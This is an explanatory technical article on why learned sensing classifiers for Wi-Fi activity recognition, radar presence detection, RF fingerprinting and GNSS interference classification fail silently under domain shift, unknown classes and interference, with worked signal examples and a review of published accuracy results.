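# Silent failure of learned sensing models: domain shift, interference, calibration and open-set rejection

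## What a learned sensing classifier does and how it fails silently

A learned sensing model is a program that infers something about the physical world from a sensor's signal, using patterns that a training procedure extracts from labelled examples. Older systems used rules that an engineer wrote. Most learned sensing models are classifiers, which assign each stretch of signal to one class from a fixed list. Engineers have built classifiers that use Wi-Fi signals to determine whether a person is walking or lying down, radar echoes to detect whether anyone is in a room, radio transmissions to identify the device that sent them, and noise in a satellite-navigation band to identify the kind of jammer nearby.

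Many of these classifiers are more than 90% accurate under the conditions they were trained in. When conditions change, the classifier makes more errors but still produces labels at the same rate, often with the same confidence. A silent failure is a rise in a model's errors that its outputs do not reveal.

For example, an elderly man lives alone with a Wi-Fi activity classifier running on two routers in his living room. His daughter gets a message when the labels indicate a possible problem. Over a few months, he moves the sofa and gets a dog, and the neighbour's router becomes much busier.

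### From a packet to a label

Wi-Fi can sense people because a receiver must already measure the radio path to decode data. A packet reaches the receiver along many paths at once, some direct and others reflected off walls, furniture and people. Each path delays and weakens its copy of the signal by a different amount. The copies add up at the antenna, where they reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. At 5 GHz the wavelength is about 6 cm, so a movement of a few centimetres changes the sum. Geraci, Meneghello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wi-Fi* that a person doesn't need to carry a device, because the body itself reflects and scatters the waves.

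Wi-Fi spreads each packet over many narrow frequency slots, or subcarriers, and opens it with training symbols whose content is fixed in advance. By comparing the symbols that arrived with the symbols that the transmitter sent, the receiver gets one complex number per subcarrier:

H = A·exp(jφ)

The amplitude A measures how much the path strengthened or weakened the wave, and the phase φ measures how far the path shifted the wave within its cycle. Together they are called channel state information, or CSI. A receiver normally needs CSI only to undo the distortion in the rest of the packet, but a sensing system stores it. Researchers have mostly needed modified firmware to get CSI. The Wi-Fi amendment 802.11bf sets a common format for the measurement reports but, as Geraci and colleagues note, leaves the sensing algorithms to each vendor, including any check on whether the labels are right.

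*From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that illustrates the remaining steps. The researchers placed two household routers on opposite walls of a laboratory of about 46 square metres, and the receiver measured the channel 150 times a second on each of four antennas. They kept the amplitudes, dropped the phases, and reduced the 2,048 subcarriers to 256. They then cut the stream into three-second windows, starting a new one every third of a second. Each window has 450 time steps by 256 subcarriers for each antenna, or about 460,000 numbers in all.

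A neural network reduces each antenna's table to four numbers. A second, small network takes the sixteen numbers from the four antennas and computes twelve scores, one for each class. The classes are eleven activities, such as walking, sitting and lying down, and an empty room.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Softmax is the operation that turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

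p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

If sitting scores 5, lying down 2 and empty room 1, ignoring the other nine classes, softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the system reports "sitting" with 93.6% confidence. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 would have given the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The percentages also add up to 100 for any input, so one of the listed classes always gets the highest percentage.

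The classifier reached a median accuracy of 96.6% over ten training runs, but on very limited data. One person performed each activity for 80 seconds, for a total of sixteen minutes of recording, and the test windows came from the same recordings as the training windows. Cotti and colleagues themselves call high accuracy under the original conditions insufficient for deployment.

### What goes into other sensing models

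Presence detectors often use radar. *HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) uses a 60 GHz radar that sends out chirps, which are short sweeps of rising frequency. An echo's delay gives an object's distance, and the change in the echo from chirp to chirp gives the object's speed, so the detector's input is an image with distance on one axis and speed on the other.

The other classifiers start from I/Q samples, which digitally record a received radio waveform as two components. One measures how strongly the signal matches a reference wave, and the other measures how strongly it matches the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

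RF fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the small distortions that its oscillator, mixer and amplifier leave in the signal. The networks in *TrustAgent-RFF* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) take windows of 256 I/Q pairs and output one of the devices enrolled beforehand. Modulation classification identifies how a transmitter has encoded its bits on the wave, which a receiver must know before it can decode them. *Beyond Raw IQ* (Swarup and Hiremath, 2026) converts 1,024 complex samples into 2,048 real numbers, from which the classifier picks one of eleven modulations.

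In *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025) mounted a satellite navigation receiver on a bridge over a German highway to detect jammers in passing vehicles. The receiver records 20-millisecond snapshots. Software turns each snapshot into a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength by time and frequency, and a standard image-recognition network with a softmax layer sorts the spectrograms by type of interference. In *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*, Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı (2026) explain that a receiver must identify the type of interference before it can choose a countermeasure, because a filter that removes a steady tone does little against a fast sweep.

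### Loud and silent failures

If one of the man's routers loses power, no packets arrive, so the software has no window of CSI to classify. The daughter's app shows an error, which alerts her to the failure so she can do something about it.

During a silent failure, the whole system keeps running. The classifier still outputs twelve probabilities three times a second, and the app still shows "sitting" when he is lying on the floor. Nobody records what he is really doing, so the daughter has nothing to compare the labels with.

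A classifier's confidence can stay high when its accuracy drops, so it is not a reliable warning of failure. In *CSI-Agent*, Zhao, Liu and Wang (2026) applied trained models to public Wi-Fi recordings made under conditions outside the training data. Between 49.6% and 69.2% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9 were wrong, depending on the new conditions.

The pattern is not universal, and good laboratory results do not show where it will occur. Liu and colleagues ran the same check on five RF fingerprinting datasets and found that between 3.0% and 83.9% of confident predictions were wrong. The highest error rate came from a dataset in which the distance between transmitter and receiver changed, even though the six networks tested were 84% to 93% accurate at the training distances. The lowest came from a dataset on which the same six designs were only 42% to 65% accurate under training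 conditions.

The harm from an unflagged error depends on how the rest of the system uses the classifier's output. *PhyCal* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes modulation classifiers as becoming "silently overconfident" when the radio channel changes. A single wrong label then sends a frame to a demodulator that cannot read it, and the packet is lost. Somebody may notice the loss, but packets get lost for many reasons, and nothing identifies the classifier as the cause. The same problem affects image classifiers. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes image classifiers whose confident predictions, including the wrong ones, pass automatically into the next stage of a system.

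### The sofa, the dog and the neighbour

The three events in the living room can all produce wrong labels, but they call for different remedies.

Moving the sofa causes a domain shift. A domain is the set of conditions under which data is recorded, such as the room, person, day, device and receiver. In a domain shift, these conditions differ between training and use while the task and its classes stay the same. Here, the sofa now reflects some of the waves from a different place. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 studies of this problem and notes that even the same person repeating the same action produces different signals after a change of position or orientation. The man still walks, sits and lies down, so all twelve labels remain usable and only the learned link between signal and label is out of date. A few labelled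 examples from the rearranged room may repair that link, and training on more varied rooms might have prevented the problem.

The dog belongs to an unknown class, meaning one with no label in the training set. When the man goes out and the dog trots across the carpet, "walk" is wrong, and "empty room" is a poor description because something is moving. Fine-tuning on the existing twelve labels cannot help, since it would only strengthen the dog's association with one of them. The system has to reject the input, or its builders have to add a class. Kahya and colleagues built their radar detector around this problem, because moving objects other than people can produce human-like signals and false detections. Their earlier detector could tell a person from such an object when only one was in view, but it tended to reject the whole scene when both were, so a system that rejects the dog may also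 miss the man when they are in the room together.

The busy neighbour's Wi-Fi traffic corrupts the measurement without changing the room or the list of classes. Wi-Fi devices on a shared channel take turns, so the man's packets wait, and some collide with other traffic and can't be read. *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns* (2026) explains that the rate and spacing of CSI therefore depend on traffic, competition for the channel and packet loss. If only half the packets get through and the software waits for the next 450, a three-second window takes six seconds to fill, and an ordinary walk looks twice as fast in the table. *CSI-BERT2* (2024) reports that such gaps can severely degrade sensing models, and that the usual repair, drawing straight lines across them, fails when losses are high. Benchmark accuracies above 90% assume dense, regular CSI, which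 is rarely available when the same network also carries ordinary data, according to *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026). The sensible response is to measure again, reconstruct the missing data, or discard the window. New labelled examples would be of limited help, because the disturbance may last only a few hours.

The causes of silent failure overlap. Permanent interference from a busy neighbourhood amounts to a new domain. In satellite-navigation monitoring, the classifier's task is to identify interference, so a new make of jammer is an unknown class, while a new antenna or roadside site is a domain shift. Heublein and colleagues list both kinds of change among the discrepancies between their datasets.

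From the daughter's side, all three look the same: a label and a percentage.

### Is the label right, and should there be one?

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right, so that about nine in ten of the labels with 90% confidence are correct. The daughter could then choose how sure the system must be before it wakes her up, although calibration does not make the labels themselves any better. Moving the sofa can break this match, so a calibration check on the original recordings does not guarantee calibration in the rearranged room. Calibration has a more basic limit with the dog. All twelve labels are wrong for it, so the right confidence would be zero, but softmax over twelve classes always gives the leading class at least a twelfth.

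Open-set rejection decides whether an input should get a label at all. The system scores how unlike the training data the input looks and withholds the label when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more dogs, but it also rejects more ordinary windows of the man sitting in his chair. Some designs, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, can also defer the decision instead of accepting or rejecting the prediction.

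Scores of this kind also respond to changes in recording conditions, even when the activity is familiar. Cotti and colleagues tested their classifier on recordings with another receiver position, person, session or room, all with activities from the original list. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of familiar windows, a score based on softmax probabilities flagged 22.5% of the windows from changed conditions. A score from a differently trained output layer flagged 82.5%. The second score was much better at detecting change, but the researchers left label accuracy under these conditions to future work, so the result does not show how many of the flagged windows were mislabeled.

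Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors, because a model can label an unfamiliar input correctly and mislabel a familiar one. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared alarms with changes in model error, using a model that estimates radio channels instead of classifying activities. All the alarms were set to a 5% false-alarm rate. One, which monitored the network's internal activity, flagged 59% of windows from a type of channel absent from training, although the model's error there had barely changed. Another, which monitored the input signal, flagged 43% of windows from a harmless channel but only 13% from one on which the model's estimates had become much worse.

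## How changes in room, person, time and hardware alter the signal

CSI describes the sum of all the waves that reach the antenna, so the same gesture affects it differently if any of the other waves in the room changes.

### One hand movement, four results

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, write the Wi-Fi channel as a sum over paths. A simplified version, which leaves out the antenna angles and puts all movement into the delays, is:

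H(f, t) = sum over paths p of aₚ · exp(−j2πf·τₚ(t)) + error

Here aₚ is the strength of path p, τₚ is its delay, f is the frequency, and the error term covers noise and hardware distortion. A wave that bounces off a wall has a constant delay, but when a wave bounces off a moving hand, its delay varies with the hand's position, which changes its phase.

Two paths are enough to show the problem. Suppose the direct wave has strength 1, the wave reflected from a hand has strength 0.5, and the wavelength is 6 cm. The hand then moves so that the reflected path grows by 1.5 cm, which is a quarter of a wavelength and turns the phase by 90 degrees. If θ is the phase difference between the two waves, the amplitude of the sum is:

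|H| = √(1² + 0.5² + 2 · 1 · 0.5 · cos θ) = √(1.25 + cos θ)

The result depends on where θ starts:

| Situation | Amplitude before | Amplitude after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two waves start in step | 1.50 | 1.12 | Falls 25% |
| The reflected path starts 3 cm longer | 0.50 | 1.12 | Rises 124% |
| The reflected path starts 0.75 cm shorter | 1.40 | 1.40 | Same at start and end |
| The waves start in step, with a chair added | 1.58 | 1.41 | Falls 11% |

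The first three rows differ only in where the person stands. The reflected wave travels to the body and back, so moving as little as 1.5 cm farther away can lengthen its path by 3 cm and turn a fall in amplitude into a rise.

The last row shows the effect of furniture. The chair reflects another wave of strength 0.5, which arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The static part of the sum becomes 1 − 0.5j instead of 1. As the hand moves, its own wave goes from 0.5 to −0.5j, so the total goes from 1.5 − 0.5j to 1 − 1j. Although the chair doesn't move, it reduces the gesture's effect on the amplitude by more than half.

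Turning the body also changes the direction of a movement relative to the devices. A hand moving directly away from both the transmitter and the receiver quickly lengthens the reflected path. If the hand moves so that the sum of its distances to the two devices stays constant, the path length and therefore the phase do not change. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes how some researchers therefore spread antennas or receivers around the person, so that a movement with little effect on one path still changes another.

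In a real measurement, this calculation applies to each subcarrier separately. The phase difference depends on frequency, and it changes by a full cycle across an 80 MHz channel if the reflected path is 3.75 m longer than the direct one. The same gesture then raises the amplitude on some subcarriers and lowers it on others, and a small shift in position alters which subcarriers rise and which fall.

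Subtracting the average amplitude doesn't remove this dependence, because the unmoving waves also determine how much the amplitude changes and in which direction. A system can instead try to subtract the unmoving waves from the complex channel before it computes amplitudes. Jiang and colleagues point out that this doesn't deal with new devices or people, and that it can also filter out slow movements and postures. Losing those would be a serious limitation for the man in the living room, since a person lying still is almost part of the background.

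### Different receivers, clocks and days

Two receivers can report different CSI even in an unchanged room. *FuseFi* (Dong, Yang and Srivastava, 2026) models the measurement as the true channel multiplied by two unwanted factors. One depends on the packet's format and varies by subcarrier. The other is an overall gain, which changes from packet to packet because transmitters adjust their power and receivers amplify weak signals. These gain changes can alter the measurement more than a person moving does. The FuseFi activity classifier therefore scales every packet to the same total strength. Without that step, its accuracy fell from 96.9% to 92.7%.

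Phase is even less stable. The transmitter and receiver each have their own oscillator, and at 5 GHz a mismatch of one part per million turns the phase by five cycles every millisecond until the receiver corrects for it. A small error in detecting the start of a packet adds a phase that grows steadily with frequency, just as a longer path would. Many systems therefore use only amplitudes and lose information about distance and direction.

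The chip also determines the shape of the measurement table. For *CSI-Bench*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded CSI from household devices with chips from five manufacturers. On a 40 MHz channel, one NXP chip reported 58 subcarriers and a Qualcomm chip reported 128, while a Broadcom chip combined neighbouring subcarriers and reported 28. Some devices delivered measurements at steady intervals and others in clusters. The researchers padded or cut the tables to a common size, but the same row can still represent different frequencies on different chips.

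The frequency band also changes how much a given movement shifts the signal's phase. A 2.4 GHz wave is about 12.5 cm long, so the hand movement in the example shifts its phase by 43 degrees instead of 90.

Over days and weeks, several of these changes can happen together. People move furniture and devices, a router switches channels, oscillators shift with temperature and age, and the hardware fingerprints of ship transmitters drift. Cotti and colleagues note that a person's position and posture can change within minutes during a single recording, so its early parts differ physically from its late parts. It is hard to say how much time alone reduces accuracy, because the main studies of new rooms, people and devices don't train on one day and test on the same person, room and equipment weeks later.

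### How much accuracy falls

An experiment in *RISE* (Zhai, Tang and colleagues, 2021) removed almost every source of variation except position and furniture. The researchers programmed a robotic arm to perform six gestures, such as drawing a circle, in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves. They trained two existing gesture recognisers with the arm in one position. Both scored 100% there, since the arm repeated each gesture almost exactly. When the researchers moved the arm to either of two other positions, or put a chair in either of two places, accuracy fell below 40%. Guessing would give about 17%. One of the recognisers failed even though it had also trained on artificial samples computed for the two other arm positions.

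The robotic arm rules out differences between people as the cause, but the result may exaggerate what would happen in a home. This is because a single chair makes up a large part of the channel in a room with almost no other reflections, and because both recognisers had real training data from only one position. Zhai and colleagues doubted that designers could anticipate every such change, so they built a method that rejects predictions likely to be wrong.

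Changing the person can reduce accuracy almost as much. FuseFi recognises activities from ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, in this case from two phones streaming video. Eight people each performed six activities, such as walking, sitting and boxing, for two minutes per activity in one office. Dong and colleagues cut the recordings into four-second windows, mixed the windows from all eight people, and trained the model on a random 80%. Accuracy on the rest was 96.9%. When they instead trained on seven people and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each person, accuracy fell to 41.6%. On another dataset, the same change reduced FuseFi's accuracy from 89.6% to 43.2% and that of an older model, CSI-BERT2, from 88.1% to 40.1%, so the problem isn't specific to FuseFi or its recordings.

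Retraining only the network's last layer on a little labelled data from the new person recovered most of the lost accuracy. Five windows per activity, or about two minutes of data in total, raised accuracy to 91.3%, and ten raised it to 94.7%.

This recovery is encouraging but doesn't show that the model adapted to the person. Each person recorded each activity only once, so the labelled windows came from the same two-minute recordings as the test windows. The retrained layer could have learned the channel conditions during those minutes instead. Dong and colleagues warn that a new person in their data can also mean a new session, with different device placement and interference. A stronger test would retrain the layer on data from one day and test it on the same person a week later.

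CSI-Bench comes closer to everyday use. The full dataset has 461 hours of recordings from 35 people, 26 environments and 16 types of device, and participants placed the devices where they liked. The smaller activity-recognition part covers six people, six homes, 11 types of device and five activities: walking, running, jumping, waving and sitting while breathing. Zhu and colleagues tested a Transformer neural network on data kept out of training. Accuracy was 61.8% on two new types of device, 54.9% in a new home and 54.7% on a new person.

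The cross-domain drop in score is either 26 to 33 points or 14 to 21 points, depending on which model Zhu and colleagues tested. They describe it as a model trained on three tasks at once, which scored 88.1% under familiar conditions. But the cross-domain figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for a model trained only on activities, which scored 75.4% under familiar conditions.

A later study, *FSTC-Encoder* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027), suggests an even larger gap. It uses weighted F1, a score that reflects both missed and false detections in each class. The study's own, newer design scored 93.3% under familiar conditions, 61.3% on new devices, 52.6% in a new home and 59.9% on a new person. The study also lists 94.5% for the Transformer under familiar conditions, while Zhu and colleagues report 75.5% on the same measure.

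These figures cover only one new person, one new home and two new types of device. With only six people and six homes, the effects of person and home may overlap. Zhu and colleagues also filtered out recordings with irregular timing, unstable amplitudes or signal dropouts, which a deployed system would have to handle.

Poor conditions can lower accuracy even without a new person or home. In the dataset's fall-detection task, the best model classified 97.3% of the easy test samples correctly, but only 77.9% of the medium samples, which included interference from a fan, and 68.8% of the hard ones, which included data from a cheaper chip. The medium and hard groups were small, so their percentages are rough.

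### How test data leaks into training

High starting scores make these losses look surprising, but some of the scores are high because the test data closely resembles the training data. Sensing systems usually cut a continuous recording into overlapping windows. If each window has L samples and a new one starts every s samples, neighbouring windows share this fraction of their samples:

overlap = (L − s) / L

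The classifier by Cotti and colleagues uses windows of 450 samples and starts a new one every 50, so neighbouring windows share 89% of their data. If a researcher randomly assigned 80% of these windows to training and the rest to testing, a test window in the middle of the recording would have a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. The classifier could then do well by memorising near-copies. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) describes the result as an illusion of perfect accuracy in activity recognition.

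*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured how scores change with the overlap between consecutive windows. Each window had 700 samples, so starting a new one at every sample gave 99.86% overlap. In 43 matched pairs of runs with random splits, increasing the step between windows from 2 samples to 20 lowered precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) by a median of 4.2 percentage points. In 14 pairs, increasing the step from 2 to 100 lowered precision by 25.6 points. Larger steps also leave fewer training windows, so leakage doesn't account for the whole drop. The paper recommends reporting the overlap with every score from a random split and treating that score as an upper bound.

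Cotti and colleagues divided each activity's recording into four equal stretches instead of splitting it randomly. They used the first 70% of each stretch for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. This keeps near-copies of training samples out of the test set while still testing on early and late parts of the recording. But each activity lasted only 80 seconds, so every test portion began about two seconds after a training portion ended, and a good score is little evidence of how the model would perform the next day.

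Windows that don't overlap can also leak information. Each two-minute recording in the FuseFi study gave 30 windows, of which on average 24 were available for training and six for testing. The furniture, the devices and the person's clothes were probably the same in all 30. If something in the background differed between the walking and sitting recordings, a classifier could use it to tell the activities apart without learning much about movement. Testing on a new person or session removes this shortcut, which may explain part of FuseFi's 55-point fall.

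Even tests on new conditions vary in strictness. The gesture recogniser Wi-CBR averaged 97.2% on the usual splits of Widar3.0, a public gesture dataset. Its average fell to 89.2% when Wang and colleagues, in the FSTC-Encoder study, held out each location, orientation and room in turn while letting the other conditions vary.

### Systems that lost less

Large losses are not inevitable. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BeamLens, a system that recognises 12 activities from beamforming feedback. A device sends this compressed description of the channel to its router so the router can aim its signal. A laptop can record the feedback without modified firmware.

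BeamLens addresses the problem in the two-path calculation. It estimates the direction and delay of each path and maps them, so that a reflection from the body appears in a different place from one off a wall. It then subtracts the static background. Two routers, one with a horizontal row of antennas and one with a vertical row, provide two views of the person. The network trains on unlabelled recordings of people moving freely before it learns any activities.

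The researchers tested BeamLens with eight people in two laboratories and a corridor. When the training data included all three places, accuracy was 91.3%, 89.5% and 89.7%. When they excluded the test location from training, accuracy fell to 87.8%, 87.3% and 86.6%, a loss of 2.2 to 3.5 points. Excluding the test person lowered average accuracy from 90.2% to 87.2%. Leakage between overlapping windows can't explain the high starting scores, because the researchers assigned each whole recording to training, tuning or testing.

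This is good evidence that a new room or person need not ruin a classifier, but the equipment and its arrangement were the same everywhere, with the two links 2 m apart and the person at a set distance between them. A home with a router behind the television would be a harder test. All eight people took part in all three places, and no reported test combined a new person with a new room. Data collection lasted four months, but the main split mixed recordings at random, so it doesn't test a model trained on the first month's data on data from the last month.

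It is also unclear which part of the design kept the losses small. Zhang and colleagues credit background subtraction and training on unlabelled data, but they tested the effect of removing components in familiar rooms with familiar people.

Jiang and colleagues instead tried to cover more variety in training. They combined 14 public datasets, totalling 1.3 million samples recorded in many rooms with several kinds of hardware. During pretraining, they hid 80% of each sample and trained a network to reconstruct the hidden parts, which requires no activity labels. They then trained the network on labelled data for each task and tested it on people, rooms or walking routes missing from that labelled data. Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points compared with a network trained only on the labelled data.

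The results in new rooms show both the benefit and how much of the problem remains:

| Dataset and task | Familiar conditions, no pretraining | New room, no pretraining | New room, with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRF55, activities | 76.4% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| WiMANS, activities | 47.8% | 37.7% | 47.3% |
| Widar3.0, gestures | 91.5% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| GaitID, identifying people | 96.2% | 50.4% | 66.1% |

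Pretraining nearly tripled accuracy on XRF55, which has 55 activities, but four out of five predictions in a new room were still wrong. The pretrained network came close to the original score only on WiMANS, where that score was already low.

More pretraining data helped more than a larger network. Each tenfold increase in data raised accuracy in new conditions by roughly the same amount, though pretraining on only about 1,300 samples gave worse results than no pretraining. Increasing the network from about 15 million to 86 million parameters added less than one point. The gains from more data hadn't levelled off at 1.3 million samples, but continuing the trend would take far more recordings than the public datasets contain.

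The benefit of pretraining also varied when the researchers pretrained on 5 GHz recordings, then trained and tested on the 2.4 GHz part of WiMANS. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 40.2% on new people, but only from 17.4% to 17.7% in a new room. To test new hardware, they excluded one router model from pretraining, then trained and tested on labelled data from that router. Activity accuracy rose from 92.6% to 95.6%. Pretraining can therefore help on a new router when labelled examples from it are available, but the test did not measure accuracy when someone replaces their home router without retraining the classifier.

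## How interference alters the signal

A neighbour's router can change what a Wi-Fi classifier receives even when nothing in the room has moved. Its transmissions can overlap with a packet and corrupt the measurement, or occupy the channel, so fewer packets arrive and the classifier gets fewer measurements of each movement.

### Interference inside the channel estimate

If x is a known training symbol on one subcarrier, H is the true channel, i is interference and n is noise, the receiver gets:

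y = Hx + i + n

Dividing by x gives the channel estimate:

y/x = H + (i + n)/x

The receiver estimates the channel using only the received signal y and the known transmitted signal x, so it can't separate the interference from the room's effect on the signal. A classifier trained on these estimates receives both as "the channel". Dong and colleagues' version of the model has no separate interference term and includes everything unwanted in the noise term n.

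In the two-path example, the amplitude was 1.50 when the direct wave and the hand's reflection were in step, and moving the hand lowered it to 1.12. If the hand stays still but interference adds a component of amplitude 0.5 to the estimate, with a phase that varies from packet to packet, the total amplitude can take any value between 1.00 and 2.00, a wider range than the hand movement produced. The interference is about 9.5 dB weaker than the signal, and Wi-Fi's slower data rates can work at that level, so the packet may still arrive without error.

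Wei, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *From Real to Complex*, measured this in an apartment. They placed two radio nodes 5 m apart, with three walls between them, while a person sat, lay down, stood and walked. The nodes covered 125 MHz, much more than an ordinary Wi-Fi channel. They then added a pair of Wi-Fi devices communicating on one 20 MHz channel inside that band. The four activities still produced clearly different CSI outside that channel, but the differences were hard to see within it, and an ordinary sensor using that channel would have recorded only the affected part.

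Some measurements in the occupied channel stayed almost unchanged, so Wei and colleagues classified blocks of packets together and used each packet's SNR when combining the results. This beat the other methods they tried by up to 10%. They also recommend updating the training data for each new interference environment, which would be hard in the living room, where the neighbour's traffic can change within minutes.

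Interference can also be mistaken for a person. In *Et Tu Alexa?*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) detected people from outside a building by measuring how much Wi-Fi amplitudes fluctuated over a few seconds, since movement makes them fluctuate more. As a privacy defence, they had the access point send extra signals that disturbed these measurements. The detection rate fell to 47% and the false positive rate rose to 50%, so the detector was no better than chance. A neighbour's router would probably do less damage than signals designed for this purpose, but it could make an empty room look occupied in the same way.

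### Motion sampled too slowly

When a person moves directly away from both Wi-Fi devices at 1 m/s, the reflected path grows by 2 m every second. At a wavelength of 6 cm, that is 33 cycles per second. To capture the change correctly, the receiver needs more than two measurements per cycle, or about 67 a second.

At 20 measurements a second, the path goes through 1.67 cycles between one measurement and the next. Whole cycles leave no trace, and 1.67 cycles forward gives the same reading as a third of a cycle backward. The change therefore appears at a third of 20 Hz, or about 7 Hz. This error is called aliasing. For a change at frequency f and R evenly spaced measurements a second:

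apparent frequency = |f − R · (f/R rounded to the nearest whole number)|

| Speed of movement | True frequency | Apparent frequency at 100 measurements a second | Apparent frequency at 20 measurements a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 7 Hz | 7 Hz | 7 Hz |
| 0.6 m/s | 20 Hz | 20 Hz | 0 Hz |
| 1.0 m/s | 33 Hz | 33 Hz | 7 Hz |
| 1.2 m/s | 40 Hz | 40 Hz | 0 Hz |

At the lower rate, movement at 1 m/s looks like movement at 0.2 m/s, and someone walking steadily at 1.2 m/s looks motionless. A real walk wouldn't disappear completely, because speed varies, limbs swing and packets arrive at uneven intervals. But when intervals are uneven, a few badly timed packets can miss the peak of a movement.

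Ordinary Wi-Fi traffic is often this slow. In two-minute recordings, *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns* measured an average of 67 packets a second for video streaming, 27 for web browsing, 23 for email and 10 when nobody was using the network. The rate during video streaming ranged from 1 to 352. So the neighbour isn't the only possible cause, because the man's own network may carry too little traffic for sensing at night, when it transmits little besides the router's regular announcements.

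A sensing system can send extra packets to measure the channel more often, but Dong and colleagues cite evidence that this cuts the network's data throughput by more than 40%. The extra packets can also collide with other traffic, and in one dataset up to 14.5% went missing at 100 packets a second. Dong and colleagues' system instead measures the channel from every packet the network already sends. In a test household, about 70% of packets carried no user data even during video streaming, and a system that reads only data packets would discard those measurements.

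A classifier can still work with slow sampling because it only has to tell activities apart, not reconstruct the whole movement. The length of a movement, its rough shape and its pattern across subcarriers may be enough. The required rate varies a lot between systems. *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns* cites gesture recognisers that deteriorate below 100 measurements a second and a fall detector that needs at least 600. It trains one network to handle many rates and uneven gaps by discarding measurements at random during training.

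The failure becomes silent when software fills the gaps. The activity classifier by Cotti and colleagues takes 450 rows of data for three seconds of movement. At 20 packets a second, only 60 of those rows would be measured, and linear interpolation would supply the other 390. The table would still be the right size, and the classifier could not detect that 87% of it was interpolated.

Tests of this problem often lack real interference. Most public datasets come from channels without competing traffic, so *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* simulates a busy channel by deleting measurements from dense recordings, either at regular intervals or independently at random. Real losses may cluster when a neighbour starts a large download. The measurements left after deletion also contain none of the neighbour's signal, so a classifier can pass this test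 and still fail when interference corrupts the channel estimate.

*RF-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Signal Adapted Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) argues that interference from other Wi-Fi devices, Bluetooth and microwave appliances makes crowded Wi-Fi channels a poor basis for robust activity recognition. The gains from using every packet and training on varied rates suggest that this claim is too strong when interference only disrupts sampling, though they are weaker evidence against it when interference corrupts the measurements.

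### Interference between radars

A chirp radar compares each returning echo with the chirp it is still sending. The radar sent the echoed signal earlier, so its frequency differs from that of the current chirp, and the size of the difference gives the distance. A filter removes frequency differences too large to come from objects within range.

A second radar's chirp can get through this filter. If the two radars sweep at different rates, their frequencies may cross, and the difference is briefly small enough to pass. *Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2022) shows the resulting burst. If one chirp rises by 30 MHz per microsecond and the other by 20, and the filter passes differences of up to 10 MHz in either direction, the burst lasts only 2 microseconds of a 60-microsecond chirp. It can still overwhelm the echoes, because it travels directly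 from one radar to the other, while an echo has to go out and back. When the radar converts the signal into an image of distance and speed, the burst spreads over much of the image and can hide a weak reflection, such as that of a person sitting still.

Two radars with the same sweep rate can produce a more deceptive error, because the difference between their frequencies stays constant during the chirp, as it would with an echo from a real object. If the second radar's chirp arrives 0.1 microseconds after the first radar starts its own, it looks like an echo from 15 m away. *Prior-Guided Deep Interference Mitigation for FMCW Radars* (2021) lists hidden targets and such ghost targets among the effects of mutual interference. Interference between radars with different settings is more common, according to *Complex Signal Denoising and Interference Mitigation for Automotive Radar* (2019).

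In a small experiment for *Taming and Leveraging Interference in Mobile Radar Networks* (2020), researchers pointed two 77 GHz radars at each other and trained classifiers to separate interfering chirps from ordinary reflections. A classifier using hand-designed features labelled every test chirp correctly. Classifiers without those features made no errors on the training data but labelled every ordinary reflection in the test data as interference. The paper attributes this to too little training data for a model with no prior knowledge of the difference. Class imbalance may also have contributed, since the dataset had 36,950 interfering chirps and only 3,692 ordinary ones.

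A presence detector that used such a classifier to discard interference would also discard the signals from people. However, the experiment didn't directly test a presence or activity classifier. Much of the neural network research in this area aims to remove interference from the radar signal, and it remains unclear how often a learned presence detector would mislabel a room with a second radar nearby.

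### Jammertest Norway 2025

In satellite-navigation monitoring, the classifier has to identify the interference itself, so a silent failure can lead an operator or receiver to select the wrong countermeasure.

Realistic examples of interference are difficult to record because deliberately disturbing satellite navigation is normally illegal. At Jammertest, an outdoor campaign on the Norwegian island of Andøya, the authorities permit it under controlled conditions and publish a plan of what each transmitter sends and when. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, used this plan to label recordings from two areas, one around a community house in the village of Bleik (Area 1) and the other in a parking lot (Area 2).

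The team used two receivers in each area. One was a compact single-antenna module with a bandwidth of 50 MHz. The other had a four-element antenna array and a bandwidth of 100 MHz, but recorded snapshots of only 10 microseconds. The classes included steady tones, several kinds of frequency sweep, noise-like signals, rebroadcast satellite signals and spoofing, which imitates satellite signals to mislead a receiver.

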